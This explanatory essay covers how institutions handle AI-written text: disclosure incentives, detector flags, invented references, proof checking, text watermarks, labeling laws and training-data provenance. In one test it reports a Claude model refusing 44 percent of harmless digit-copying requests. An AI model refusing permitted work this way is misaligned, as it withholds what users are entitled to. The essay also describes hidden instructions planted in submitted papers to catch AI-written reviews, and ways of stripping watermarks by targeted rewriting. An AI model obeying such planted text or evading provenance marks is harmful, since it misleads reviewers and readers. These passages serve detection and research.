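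In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, warnings on some false headlines also made participants more willing to share the headlines without warnings. The effect disappeared when Pennycook and colleagues also marked some of the true headlines "TRUE", because people could then see that an unmarked headline had not been checked. A journal could similarly ask every author for a statement about AI use, including those who used none, as De Bie recommends for mathematics. A missing statement would then mean that the author had not answered.

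It is reasonable to draw some conclusion from a missing label, but how much depends on how many writers disclose. If b is the base rate, d is the share of AI-written texts that carry a label, and no human text carries one, then

AI share of unlabeled texts = b(1 − d) / (1 − bd)

In the American newspapers that Russell and colleagues studied, about 9 percent of articles appeared to involve AI, and about 5 percent of those disclosed it. The AI share among unlabeled articles is then 8.6 percent, hardly lower than the share among all articles. A reader who assumed that 90 percent of AI articles carried a label would estimate that only 1 percent of unlabeled articles involved AI. With so little disclosure, the few labels that do appear could make readers far too confident that unlabeled articles were written without AI.

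Recent experiments have found this spillover with AI labels, though they used images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users six AI images and six real photographs. Labeling three of the AI images reduced people's belief that the events in those images had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and increased their belief in the unlabeled images by about a fifth as much. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

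The spillover is small for each image, but it could affect many more items than the labels do. Readers may also treat an AI label as a judgment of whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people who judged news claims shown beside images. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but also made them doubt true claims with AI images and believe more false claims with human-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

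Labels on text may work differently from labels on images, since an image can serve as evidence that an event happened and a paragraph usually can't. The Debrief reports that in an experiment with more than 400 participants, an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible.

### An illustrative model of the writer's choice

A small model with invented numbers can show how detectors and disclosure rules depend on each other. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs a writer 5 units, in lost trust or a harsher review, and that getting caught concealing it costs 40. If the chance of getting caught is p, then

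expected cost of concealing = 40p

At a 10 percent chance of being caught, a writer who conceals AI use loses 4 units on average, compared with 5 for disclosing, so a writer who cares only about these losses will stay silent. At 20 percent, the average loss from concealing rises to 8 units, and disclosure is the better choice. The two losses are equal at 5/40, or 12.5 percent.

The chance of getting caught is usually much lower than the share of AI text that a detector catches. Suppose a journal scans half its submissions with a detector that catches 90 percent of undisclosed AI text, but acts on only a quarter of those flags. A writer who doesn't disclose then has a 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 11 percent, chance of getting caught, and staying silent is still the better choice for the writer. Acting on 30 percent of the flags would raise the chance to 13.5 percent, enough to make disclosure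 worthwhile. A better detector would help less, since even a perfect one would raise the chance from 11 percent to only 12.5 percent.

In this model, authors would lose nothing by concealing AI use if there were no detection. But if the journal allows AI, a detector's flag alone would not show that an author had done anything wrong. The journal also needs a clear disclosure rule so that it can act on a false or missing statement.

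The 40-unit penalty for exposure is probably too high if the only punishment is lost trust. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else was worse than disclosure, but not that it was eight times worse. If it were only twice as bad, writers would be better off disclosing only when the chance of getting caught exceeded 50 percent. Journals would probably need formal penalties, such as rejection, to deter concealment at realistic detection rates.

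Those penalties would also fall on some people who had not used AI. If an honest human writer who is falsely flagged and punished loses the same 40 units, and the chance of this happening is f, the expected loss is 40f, or 0.4 units at 1 percent and 0.004 at 0.01 percent. Above 12.5 percent, human writers would do better to claim falsely that they had used AI. The 2023 detectors flagged most of the TOEFL essays, so if every flag had led to punishment, the chance of a false punishment would have been far above 12.5 percent for those writers.

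Suppose a journal receives 800 manuscripts from people who used no AI and 200 from people who did. At first, AI users have a 10 percent chance of being caught, and the others have a 0.1 percent chance of being wrongly punished. The table compares two ways to make all 200 AI users disclose.

| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Chance of catching concealment | Chance of punishing a human writer | Total cost to the 800 human writers |
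|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: silence wins | 5 | 10% | 0.1% | 32 |
| Stricter enforcement | 5 | 20% | 1% | 320 |
| Milder response to disclosure | 3 | 10% | 0.1% | 32 |

Both changes leave writers better off disclosing AI use than concealing it, but stricter enforcement does ten times as much harm to the human writers. The increase depends on the invented error rates, and a journal that doubled its scanning with a very accurate detector would do much less harm.

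Staiman opposes detectors partly because they are unreliable, a criticism that is no longer fair to the best ones. Staiman also argues that authors take screening for AI to mean that using it is forbidden, even at journals that allow it. If so, screening could make authors more afraid to disclose AI use as well as more likely to be caught hiding it, and the two effects could cancel out.

Friendlier wording probably isn't enough to reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use, since it didn't help in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. A journal has more control over its referees than over its readers. It could promise not to reject papers for permitted AI use, and show referees statements about AI help with language only after they had made their recommendations. Referees would still need to know early about AI help with the research itself.

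The penalty for disclosing may also shrink as more people disclose. The Washington University essay argues that if everyone disclosed, an AI statement would be as boring as a software citation. Suppose the penalty falls steadily from 5 units when nobody else discloses to zero when everyone does. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, disclosure becomes the better choice only once more than 20 percent of AI users disclose. Past that threshold, writers would have a reason to disclose even without outside pressure, so a temporary push that got them there could have a lasting effect. If the chance of getting caught were only 5 percent, the threshold would be 60 percent.

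## Checking the work and the author instead of the prose

An institution can check whether the references exist, whether the proofs hold and whether the author can explain the work, instead of asking whether a model wrote the text. Hiding AI use doesn't help a writer pass, because these checks don't depend on the wording. But each check covers only part of what readers need to trust, and some take people hours, while a model can write another paper in minutes.

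### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program looked up each reference's title in two large academic indexes and found a match for 95.1 percent. It then removed non-academic sources from the rest, repaired badly extracted titles and searched Google Scholar for anything still missing.

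Some real works appear in no index, so a missing title doesn't prove that a model invented the reference. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase in missing titles over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a server used mainly in law and the social sciences. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most were spread thinly across papers whose other references were real.

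An invented reference proves that nobody looked up that source, but the results may still be right, and the author may have written every sentence and used a chatbot only to compile the bibliography.

Checking whether references exist takes little more than a program and an index, yet many invented ones get through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints that contained references they could not find and were later published in journals. The journal versions kept 85.3 percent of those references, though some may be real but obscure works that there was no reason to remove.

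Reference checks will probably catch fewer careless authors as research tools improve. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that tools that retrieve real papers and verify citations with code almost never invent a reference. The remaining problem is real papers cited for claims they don't support, and somebody has to read the cited papers to find those cases.

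### Suspension for unchecked output

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Examples from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note to replace made-up data with real numbers (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026). After the suspension, authors may have to get papers through peer review before posting them. arXiv typically lifts this requirement after three peer-reviewed papers (CERN Courier, 2026).

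Anyone can verify this kind of evidence, and an author can refute it by producing the cited paper. arXiv also uses a detection program and reader complaints, but only to find suspect papers. The rule mainly catches carelessness, because someone who invents data but deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references will leave no such evidence.

arXiv typically holds all coauthors responsible, so the penalty can also apply to people who did nothing careless. arXiv makes exceptions for people listed without their consent, and it lets collaborations with thousands of members identify and discipline the person at fault.

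Reese Richardson, a research integrity specialist at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule widely. Thousands of manuscripts a year may contain invented references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, Richardson told Times Higher Education, other authors will have little reason to start checking their references.

English Wikipedia relies on similar evidence. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete an article without the usual discussion if it contains remarks meant for a chatbot's user or references that don't exist. In March 2026, its editors banned the use of models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation. Under that policy, writing style alone doesn't justify sanctions against an editor. Deleting an article is also much milder than suspending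 its author, so a mistake does less harm.

### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Mathematicians can check a result far more strictly than they can check a bibliography. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. The three withdrawn manuscripts shared a sign error and had no Lean code.

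According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three of the roughly 400 papers without code have been withdrawn, which is less than 1 percent, but that counts only the errors found so far.

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem stated in the code is correct, whoever or whatever wrote it. A reader still has to check that this is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

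aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n ≥ 3

Lean's natural numbers include zero. A version that says only "natural numbers" is therefore false, because a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any attempt to prove it. An accidental change that made a theorem easier would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a proof of the wrong result.

Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that it had, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

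Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The author considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

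Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and one person reported being able to compile it only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug in the core program that decides whether a proof is valid.

Most authors have much shorter proofs, and AI has made it easier to translate them into Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. A journal could therefore reasonably ask for Lean code in some fields. Referees would then only have to check the statement and judge its importance.

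Lean doesn't check whether a paper is clear or credits earlier work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes procedures for revising and citing its papers, and the mathematician Terence Tao announced a hub where volunteers can do some of the revision. Torres (2026) writes in *No. 031* that the volunteers are working on incomplete citations and unclear proofs. Most other fields have nothing comparable to Lean. In a clinical trial, for example, a program can recalculate the averages but can't establish that the patients existed.

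### Asking authors to explain their papers

A correct proof doesn't show that the person who submitted it understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to solve important problems without knowing the field or why anyone cares about the problems. Such authors may be unable to answer basic questions at a conference that exists partly for discussion.

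Each author may appear on at most five submissions, and the organizers publish every submission with its authors' names. Authors may use AI, but STOC's call for papers requires them to disclose substantive use and makes every listed author responsible for the paper.

STOC also requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen to explain the results and main proof ideas. Its *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides but not to generate the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

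A good talk is evidence that one author understands the paper, but it doesn't show who had the ideas or whether the proof is correct. An author can also rehearse a script and face no follow-up questions. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow expects viewers to notice an AI-written script and considers a fully faked video too expensive for now. AI-written scripts may soon be harder to notice, and faked videos may soon be cheaper to make.

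Fortnow also worries about authors who aren't native English speakers. The worry is serious because a reviewer can reject a correct paper over the talk alone, and may mistake halting English for poor understanding. Written questions would be fairer to some of these authors, but a model could answer the questions for them. The five-paper limit may also hurt students whose adviser is already an author on five other papers.

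STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The rules didn't prevent a surge, but nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Their effect on quality will be easier to judge after the committee announces its decisions in February 2027.

### Oral examinations and draft histories

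An examiner talking to a student can ask follow-up questions, which a recorded talk doesn't allow. A student who wrote an essay should be able to say why it uses one example rather than another, or what would change its conclusion. But a student can also study a generated essay beforehand, and a nervous student may explain their own work badly. The conversation tests understanding, which is often what the teacher wants to assess anyway.

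The main drawback is the time required, since twenty minutes with each of 200 students takes about 67 hours. A university could reduce that to under seven hours by questioning one student in ten, chosen at random. Random selection also avoids relying on a detector or a lecturer's suspicions, and every student would still have a reason to understand what they submit.

Draft histories take less of an examiner's time. Word processors can save earlier versions of a document, and some programs record every keystroke. When the Caine Prize trustees investigated Simbarashe Kundizeza's story, they had a forensic expert examine his drafts. A history in which an argument changes over several weeks, with abandoned paragraphs, is better evidence of authorship than the number of hours spent typing, because someone copying a chatbot's answer from another screen can spend hours typing too.

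Draft histories can make honest writers look guilty too. If someone writes by hand or in another program and pastes in the result, the history may show a whole chapter appearing in one second. A missing history is even weaker evidence, because many people have never had a reason to keep one.

A complete recording also exposes things that have nothing to do with AI. It can reveal when a student works, which opinions they deleted, or the name of a journalist's confidential source. A screen recording might capture private messages. Writers could keep the record themselves and show only the relevant parts if a question arose, but they could then leave out anything incriminating. Once most writers keep such records, people who value their privacy may come under suspicion for refusing.

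### Catching AI-written peer reviews

Conferences that ban AI in peer review can sometimes get direct evidence of a violation. The organizers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers telling any language model to include particular phrases in its review. Human readers wouldn't normally see the instructions, but a chatbot given the file would process them. The organizers rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and whose reviews contained the planted phrases.

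The phrases are much stronger evidence than a detector score because a reviewer would be very unlikely to choose them by chance. They show that somebody gave the paper to a model, but not how much of the judgment came from the model. The method misses reviewers who give the model only their own notes or who notice the hidden text. Rejecting a reviewer's own paper also punishes coauthors who may have known nothing about the review.

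### A fair procedure after a detector flag

Some universities, including Vanderbilt and KU Leuven, have switched off their AI detectors. Others could keep using them on the terms proposed by Do, who runs an education technology company: a score may justify a closer look but never decide a case, and the accused student doesn't have to prove their innocence. In a HEPI survey that Do cites, 12 percent of British undergraduates said they had put AI text directly into assessed work in 2026, up from 3 percent in 2024, so a university that stops using detectors still needs some other check.

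The ghostwriter Sally McGraw's experience shows what can happen without a clear procedure. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), McGraw recalls sending a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. She told the client she had written it all herself, but did not argue further. The client hired someone else and told NPR the choice was based on experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags, and now avoids em dashes and certain words.

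Outsiders can't establish who is right about the sample or the hiring decision. To settle such a case, an institution needs evidence other than the wording, such as drafts, invented references or a leftover chatbot remark. Dates can help too. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane ran part of her own 2019 book through a detector, which reported 98.7 percent confidence that a machine had written it. Shane could show that the book came out three years before ChatGPT, but McGraw had only an unpublished sample.

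The writer's earlier work can show whether a detector misjudges their style. If the detector also flags essays they wrote before ChatGPT, the new flag is very weak evidence of AI use. If it doesn't flag them, consistent misjudgment is less likely, but the writer's style may have changed since. Many students have no suitable earlier essays, and a timed exam is a poor substitute because people write differently under pressure.

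Before anyone decides the case, the writer should learn which passages the detector flagged, which version of the detector produced the score and what rule they may have broken. They also need enough time to find drafts and respond. A writer who used AI only for permitted editing could then say so, and the question would become whether they followed the rule.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an answer can change. Suppose a flag leaves a 65 percent chance that AI wrote a student's essay. Suppose also that 95 percent of students who wrote their essays can explain them well, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't. The examiner can update the odds:

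new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if AI wrote it / chance if the student did)

After a good explanation, the odds that AI wrote the essay are (65/35) × (30/95), or about 0.59, which is a probability of 37 percent. After a poor explanation, the odds are (65/35) × (70/5), or 26, which is a probability of about 96 percent. The conversation is useful evidence either way, but it is not conclusive.

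Whether 96 percent is enough depends on the penalty. If W is the harm of punishing an innocent writer and V is the harm of letting a guilty one go, a penalty is worth imposing only when the probability of guilt is above

W / (W + V)

If wrongly expelling a student is 99 times as bad as missing a violation, the university needs to be more than 99 percent sure. If the only consequence is a new assignment, and the two mistakes are equally bad, being more than 50 percent sure is enough. A university that is 96 percent sure a student is guilty could therefore require another essay but should not expel the student.

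Magazine editors can often avoid deciding whether AI wrote a submission. Neil Clarke, who runs the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't screen submissions with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," Clarke told NPR. Rejecting a story without accusing the writer protects the writer's reputation, and editors reject most stories anyway. But a writer who never hears about a false flag can't answer it, and could be rejected repeatedly without knowing why.

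### Whether checking can keep pace

Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Dietterich blames a relatively small proportion of authors, whose many poor papers can delay good ones by days or weeks. Since October, arXiv has allowed each author only two submissions a month. A rejected paper still counts toward the limit, as 闻乐 (2026) points out, so authors have a reason to send their best work.

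ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field.

| Venue | Earlier submissions | Recent submissions | Current limit per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 20,569 in September 2024 | 42,152 in October 2026 | 2 a month |
| STOC | About 800 for 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 | 5 |
| ICLR | 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 | 20, or 1 for newcomers |

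*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record number of submissions in October, about 4 percent more than in September, even though its limit on submissions per author had taken effect. One month is too short to judge the policy, and a limit on each author can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

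Restricting one type of paper can miss most AI-generated papers. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review, citing a rise in AI-generated text. Elazar and Antoniak found that such papers were more likely to be AI-generated than other papers (21.4 percent versus 14.0 percent). But the other papers were so much more common that they included almost six times as many AI-generated ones. The rule could also affect about half of the papers on computers and society, but only 3 percent of those on computer vision.

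Automated checks can cover far more text than people can. Torres describes EditorCheck, a program that scanned 512,000 journal papers and found more than 10,000 whose handling editor had recently published with one of the authors. A reference check could work on the same scale. But arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that new tools take work to test and soon go out of date as models change and authors adapt.

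Human review is harder to expand. Suppose every ICLR paper gets three reviews that take four hours each. Growth from 20,000 to 60,000 papers would then raise the total from 240,000 to 720,000 hours. Each author's share of the reviewing stays the same if the number of authors also triples and they all review, but it triples if the same authors submit three times as many papers. Limiting submissions per author helps in the second case, though a limit of 20 will affect few people. A limit helps arXiv less, because its pool of volunteer moderators doesn't automatically grow when more people submit.

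AI can also do some of the checking. STOC lets reviewers use language models to look for errors and earlier work, and Fortnow says recent models have become much better at checking proofs. Committee members could then spend their time deciding which papers matter. They would still need to watch for mistakes that the writing model and the reviewing model both make.

Another way to keep pace is to make authors do more of the work. Recording a talk may take an author a day, while a reviewer can skip the video unless something seems wrong. This burdens honest authors too, but the work grows with the number of papers. Someone who generates fifty papers in a weekend would have to understand and present all fifty, and language models have not sped that up nearly as much as they have sped up writing.

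## Watermarks, labelling laws and the origin of training data

Someone who collects a billion web pages to train a language model needs evidence of origin that a program can read, because they can't ask every author for drafts or an oral examination. Emily Bender wanted governments to make AI companies provide this evidence by watermarking their models' output. Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies to mark the text their models generate. But few outsiders can read these marks yet, so dataset builders still depend on the age of a page, records of who supplied it, and filters.

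### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several suitable words to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and most readers wouldn't care which. A watermark uses a secret key to influence many such choices, so that someone with the key can later check a text for the resulting pattern.

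In the method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a program divides the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token. The key and the last few tokens determine the split. The program then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often when it has a real choice. The lists change from token to token, so no word is always green. To check a text, the key holder rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

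z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of those that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone writing without the key would use about γT green tokens by chance. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and half the vocabulary is green for each token. Chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the text has 130, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 75,000 would reach 130.

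This error rate depends on chance rather than on the writer's style. Someone who writes simple, predictable English is no more likely than anyone else to use green tokens, so a watermark should avoid the bias that some AI-text detectors have against non-native writers. Very repetitive text is an exception, because a green phrase counts each time it recurs. The key holder can correct for this by counting each repeated phrase once.

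Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". SynthID-Text replaces that number with one that depends on the key and the preceding words, so both words still appear about as often as before. Google DeepMind tested it on part of the traffic to its Gemini model and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

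### Short, edited and translated text

Watermarks are much easier to detect in long texts. If 65 percent of tokens are green, as in the example, z is 2.1 for a 50-token comment but 8.5 for an 800-token article. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the same pattern for OpenAI's watermark, textGrain. With the false positive rate set at 1 percent, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages and 95 percent of 400-token passages. If few passages in a pool carry the watermark, many of the detector's flags would be wrong at that false positive rate.

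Detection also depends on the subject of the text. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so there is no choice of word for the watermark to influence. Code and mathematics contain many such points, and OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics. A developer can strengthen a green-list watermark by raising the green tokens' scores, but the model will then choose the best word less often, which makes the writing worse.

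Editing removes the watermark from more words than it changes. A replacement word carries no mark, and it also changes the lists for the words after it. Suppose an editor replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random, and each list depends on the previous four tokens. A token keeps its mark only if it and the four before it survive, and the probability of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. The expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 107, and z falls to 1.0, which is too low to indicate a watermark.

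If the editor instead replaced one continuous quarter of the text, z would still be about 3. A developer could make the lists depend on only one preceding token, which would leave z at about 2.4 after the random edits but would also make the pattern easier for outsiders to learn and forge. OpenAI's watermark is also fragile, and is detected 17 percent of the time after a quarter of the words change.

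A long text can make up for some of this loss. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that about 800 tokens were enough, on average, to detect a watermark after people had heavily paraphrased the text. But someone trying to remove a watermark can do better than an ordinary editor. United Nations University describes an attack that rewrites only the words where the model had the most freedom to choose, which carry most of the watermark.

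A watermark shows which model probably chose a text's words, not who had the ideas, so translation can remove a watermark or add one. If someone runs Claude's English through another company's translator, Claude's watermark disappears because the translator chooses every word of the new version. If a Korean researcher writes a paper and has Claude translate it into English, the paper gets a full watermark because every English word comes from Claude. Proofreading usually leaves too few of the model's words to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that companies using Claude to clean up or translate their press releases could mark them with an AI signature.

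### Which companies mark their text

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all watermark at least some text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 watermarked models as of early December 2026, including the company's current ones, and says the marks apply worldwide. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Google watermarks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID, according to Information Age.

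OpenAI has gone less far. On October 5, it announced that it would add watermarks to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers who use its models in their own software through the API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

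Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the step that adds a watermark. InfoQ (2026) notes that Google has released its text watermarking code for users of open models, but they have to choose to run it. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a human wrote a text. The text may come from an unmarked model, from an older version of a marked one, or from a marked one after heavy editing.

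Each company also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognize OpenAI's watermark. Neither company lets the public use its text detector. Anthropic offers access to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organizations, while OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert groups. Even someone with access to both would have to send every page to each company. These separate systems lack interoperability (a single way to detect marks from any provider), which is one of five criteria for judging these techniques in a study for the European Commission (2026).

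Companies also label files with signed metadata under an open standard called C2PA. The software attaches a note saying that an AI system made or processed the file, and a cryptographic signature lets anyone check who issued the note and whether it has changed. Anthropic offers a free public checker for its notes. Because the note is attached to the file, a paragraph copied from a signed document into an email arrives without it. Converting the file or taking a screenshot can also remove the note. OpenAI says it uses watermarks as well, partly to preserve a signal when the metadata is lost.

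### What the labeling laws cover

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that a machine can detect their origin. Their marking methods must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. People who publish with these systems must tell readers when AI has generated or altered a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest.

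These duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. An amendment gave providers until December 2 to add marks to systems already on the market. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 50 if it is covered, and has to convince the authorities that its own methods are adequate.

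The publishers' duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper that meets both conditions can publish an AI-written article without a label. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the review should be genuine and documented. The exception reflects the view that readers need someone to hold responsible more than they need to know whether AI wrote the text. As a result, professional publications, which dataset builders particularly value, may carry few visible labels.

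The exception does not remove the provider's duty, so the same article may still carry a watermark that only a key holder can find. But providers need not mark the results of standard editing, and the code does not cover text of under 200 tokens. Many customer reviews and forum comments are shorter than that, and readers value them mainly because they assume a person wrote them.

China's labeling rules go further. Since September 1, 2025, they have required AI services to put a visible label on generated text and a hidden one in the file's metadata. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers if they find one, and must mark a post as suspected AI content if they detect other signs. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but they must then label it themselves, and the provider must keep a record for at least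 six months.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. The act, which doesn't cover text, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them.

| Rule | Applies from | Covers text? | Main exception or gap for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, duty to mark AI output | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for existing systems) | Yes | Standard editing; very short text |
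| EU, duty to label publications | August 2, 2026 | On matters of public interest | Human review with editorial responsibility |
| China's labeling measures | September 1, 2025 | Yes | Users can request unlabeled copies; copying text loses the metadata |
| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | No | All text |

### Checking a watermark without the key

Companies publish lists of the models they watermark, but outsiders have trouble confirming these lists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to check for a watermark in Claude without Anthropic's key. The method is to ask a model to repeat a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits. The word a watermark favors depends on the preceding tokens, so if the model is watermarked, changing the digits should change how often it picks each fruit.

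The test worked on an open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked. It detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten initial configurations, although Anthropic says that model is watermarked. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text switches off the watermark when a string of tokens recurs. If the software also treats the user's prompt as earlier text, digits copied from the prompt count as a repeat, and the fruit name that follows them isn't watermarked. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on the open model but couldn't tell whether it explained the results for Claude.

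A redesigned test showed the model 40 digits with spaces between them and asked it to write them without spaces, so that the string would be new. The chance of Fable choosing the favored fruit now varied by 57 percentage points with the final digit. On two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked, it varied by only 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and it refused more often for some digits than others. Under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, this made the result inconclusive. An open model without a watermark later produced a shift of 59 points, so a large shift doesn't prove that a watermark is present.

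Anthropic then added watermarks to the two comparison models. One of them developed a shift of the same size and pattern as Fable's, without any refusals. This change is the best outside evidence that Anthropic is marking its text, but finding it depended on happening to test a model both before and after the company marked it. A regulator with access to the detector could generate some text and check it. Without that access, a researcher who finds no watermark can't tell whether the company has failed to add one or the test has missed it.

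### Archives from before ChatGPT

A dataset builder can avoid most AI text by using copies of pages saved before November 2022. The date a page was saved is better evidence than the date printed on it, because most pages have no printed date and a page's owner can change one at any time. A copy saved in 2021 can't contain an article generated in 2025.

Such an archive contains very little of the fluent, general-purpose AI text that is now hard to tell from human writing. It still contains some machine-generated text, because earlier language models were already in use on a small scale and the web had long included machine translations, automated weather reports and computer-generated spam.

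The main drawback is that the archive goes out of date. A model trained only on pages from 2021 would have no information about later elections, medical trials or scientific results. It might recommend a function that programmers have since removed from a software library, and it would not have learned words that became common after 2021. More information is missing each year, and cleaning the old pages cannot add it.

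A dataset builder can combine an old archive with newer pages. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI in about 35 percent of the pages in its web study that were dated after ChatGPT's release. If a dataset took three quarters of its text from the archive and a quarter from pages like those, about 9 percent of it would be AI text before any filtering. Using fewer new pages would lower that share, but the dataset would contain less current knowledge.

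A program can also use old text as a standard and measure how far newer text departs from it. But this standard becomes outdated too, because people's vocabulary changes for many reasons, including reading AI text. The program may gradually start to flag newer human writing as suspicious.

### Records of where the text came from

For newer text, a corpus builder can record each document's address, capture date, supplier and license, along with any statement by its author. These records are most useful when some sources contain much less AI text than others. University and government sites, for instance, have far less of it than .com sites, so the address alone can help a builder decide how closely to check a page.

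A record of who published a text doesn't show who wrote it. A company might license a newspaper's archive and know where each article came from, but some of the articles may contain undisclosed AI writing, as Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers. The newspaper would need to have asked its writers about their AI use, and the license would need to require it to pass on their answers.

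Two laws now require AI developers to publish some information about their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. In the official template, providers report when they collected web data, the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, and whether they trained the model on synthetic data they had generated for that purpose.

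California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to post a general description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the dates of collection and any cleaning they did. Developers must also say whether they used synthetic data generation.

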